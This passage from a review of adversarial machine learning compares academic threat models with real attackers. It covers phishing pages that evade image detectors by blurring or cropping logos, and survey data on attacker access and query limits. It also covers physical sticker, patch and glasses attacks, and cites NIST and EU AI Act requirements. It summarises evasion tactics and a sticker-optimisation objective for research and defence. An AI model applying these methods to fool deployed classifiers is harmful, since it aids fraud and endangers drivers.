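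The paper also gives the opposing view that researchers are finally working on the right problem. On this view, they could have invented simple versions of it, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, but chose to deal with real attackers directly. The paper answers that people who can't solve small, precisely stated problems have little hope of solving large, vague ones. Robustness to norm-bounded changes is still unsolved after a decade of work.

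This argument is strong when the large problem includes the small one. An attacker who may submit any image may also submit a slightly perturbed one, so a classifier that fails on small perturbations also fails against this attacker. The argument is weaker when the defender has other options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and that a phone can check a face's depth as well as its picture. Such measures can protect a system whose classifier remains easy to fool. A perfect solution to the small problem also would not have stopped the straight line.

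The two papers make different complaints but give nearly the same advice, which is that researchers should say whether they are trying to protect a real system or to understand how models fail, and accept being judged by that standard. A forum post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, makes the same distinction and adds that journalists and policymakers often miss it. A certificate already specifies which changes it covers, but researchers who claim that it improves security would also have to name an attacker who has some reason to stay within those changes.

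## What do real attackers do, and what do official standards require?

Some of the best evidence on real attackers comes from phishing pages, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. Some security companies use image classifiers to recognise these imitations, so phishers have a reason to try to fool the classifiers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched one company's records for signs of such attempts.

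### Phishing pages that confuse a detector

The company's detector examines the logos, layout and login forms of a webpage and calculates how likely it is to be phishing. When the result is inconclusive, a human analyst decides. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 results were inconclusive. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were inconclusive for other reasons, such as a logo missing from the detector's training data.

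The table shows what the phishers had done on those 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
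| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tactics requires gradients or knowledge of the detector. Phishers have used blurring and cropping against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot prove how a particular page was made, but a phisher who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to try anything harder.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector, which sends only borderline pages to the analysts. A page that fools such a detector completely passes as harmless, and no analyst sees it. The sample of 100 pages would therefore exclude the most successful attacks, whatever method the attackers used.

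Public records are even less complete, because people can report only the evasions they notice. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" found two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, did find cases of evasion, so attacks happen more often than the public reports suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that detects network intrusions, repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients.

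### Fooling the user as well

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to tell phishing webpages from genuine ones. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, including some of the 100 from July 2022. People recognised those real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages.

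The researchers also made their own evasive phishing pages, using four kinds of change. Three of them, including a new background image, left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing, but the fourth, adding typing errors, made people more suspicious. A new background changes far more pixels than a few wrong letters, so it is the larger change in the l0 norm, and usually in the l1 and l2 norms, even though people found the typing errors more suspicious.

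The participants knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. Draganovic's group did not tell its own 126 participants that its study was about phishing. Most of the evasive pages the security company supplied were crude, but the best ones tested deceived almost everyone. Phishers therefore have a reason to avoid only the visible changes that make a page look fake.

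### How much access do attackers have?

An image classifier is often only one of several obstacles an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that a spammer has to get past at Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than an ordinary user. Only the fourth examines the content itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that needs hundreds of queries per image, like the diffusion attack of Chen and colleagues, could easily fail at the first layer.

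Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. Without the second condition, the share rose to 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries these systems allow with the number that eleven published black-box attacks need:

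| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

Few systems set a query limit high enough for most of the attacks, but all eleven would work on systems with no limit. An attacker may also need no queries if adversarial examples made for another model work on the target. Among the respondents, 48% fine-tune models from other suppliers, so an attacker who guesses the right supplier may have a good substitute to practise on.

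The survey relies on what respondents know about their own systems, and most of their companies are in Europe or North America. Even so, more than a third of these systems give outsiders no way to collect any of the model's outputs. This weakens Carlini and Wagner's argument that the white-box assumption is realistic because attackers can train a substitute model on those outputs.

This mismatch matters less for certificates than for attacks, because a certificate that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less. But certificates also assume that the attacker makes only small changes, and this limits their value because the phishers did not keep to small changes.

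Query counts also leave out how long an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. A contestant working alone used 608 queries but finished on day 12. The winners' attack was better by the usual academic measure, the number of queries, but a real phisher would probably have preferred the faster one.

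Defenders also weigh which threats deserve their effort. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already get through.

### Stickers, patches and glasses

An attacker who changes a physical object can't control single pixels. The change has to work from different distances and angles, and a camera has to be able to see it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers for a stop sign under these conditions. Their method minimises

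λ · ‖M · δ‖ + P + average over photographs xᵢ of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target label).

The mask M restricts the perturbation δ to patches of the sign that look like graffiti. The penalty P grows when the design uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each photograph. The loss L is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label.

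Stickers on a road sign made a classifier mistake it for the intended wrong sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Anyone could see the stickers, but real signs often have graffiti on them.

The researchers tested classifiers they had built themselves, on pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign in a whole scene, using a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply to an early version of the work. Eykholt and colleagues later extended the attack to the YOLO detector.

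In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printed sticker that works in any scene. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles until classifiers labelled images containing the sticker as a toaster. One network correctly classified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the network classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence.

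If such a patch covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.5, the l2 size of the change is about 61, or 20 times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. A patch certificate could cover it if the defender had assumed a large enough patch. Brown's group argues that attackers often don't need to hide the patch, because many systems run without anyone checking the images. The patch was much weaker against a phone app it had not been designed for, and worked there only when it filled a large part of the picture.

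In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned glasses frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else. They mainly studied systems whose parameters the attacker knows, but also adapted the method to systems where the attacker doesn't know them.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold more widely. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States and tried three published attacks, including Eykholt's, to keep the cars from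 detecting stop signs and speed-limit signs. They designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors because the cars' software is secret.

This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and the researchers tried each three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when those attacks were tried on unfamiliar models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used Eykholt's method.

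Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for only a second or so, even when it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack independently has a 90% chance of working at each, it succeeds overall only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives an overall chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

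The calculation is sound, but memory doesn't explain the results very well. The car without this memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that failed to see the stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' recognition software probably mattered too.

The 6.7% rate also understates the danger from a patient attacker, who could rent the same car, try all the stickers in a car park and use the one that works. But the tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, and the stickers might work less well in traffic. Someone who only wants to cause a crash could still cover the sign with a bag, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out.

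### What official texts ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main official reference in the United States. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. According to the OECD, it matches each type of attack with possible defences and their limitations. For evasion, the defences include randomized smoothing and formal verification, the approach behind complete verifiers. The limitations include lower accuracy and extra computation, and formal verification is also hard to scale to large networks. The taxonomy describes smoothing as a defence against l2 perturbations, but it doesn't specify which norm or radius developers should use.

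The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include some uses of face recognition, to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is close to Gilmer's broad definition and doesn't limit the size of the change. The article doesn't specify a perturbation set or require a certificate.

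Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial because outsiders' access varies so much between systems. Developers therefore have to decide which attacks are realistic for their product. For a system that compares logos, the evidence from July 2022 suggests that blurring and cropping are far more realistic than invisible pixel noise. A certificate for a small norm ball could support a claim of robustness, but it would leave most of the tactics in that evidence untested.

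These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports the change.

There is also little sign that companies have adopted certificates voluntarily. Jin and colleagues knew of none in use in 2022, and Cullen and colleagues still considered them not ready in 2025. A company could be using certificates privately, since outsiders can't inspect most commercial models, but then nobody outside the company could check the proof or find out which changes it covers.
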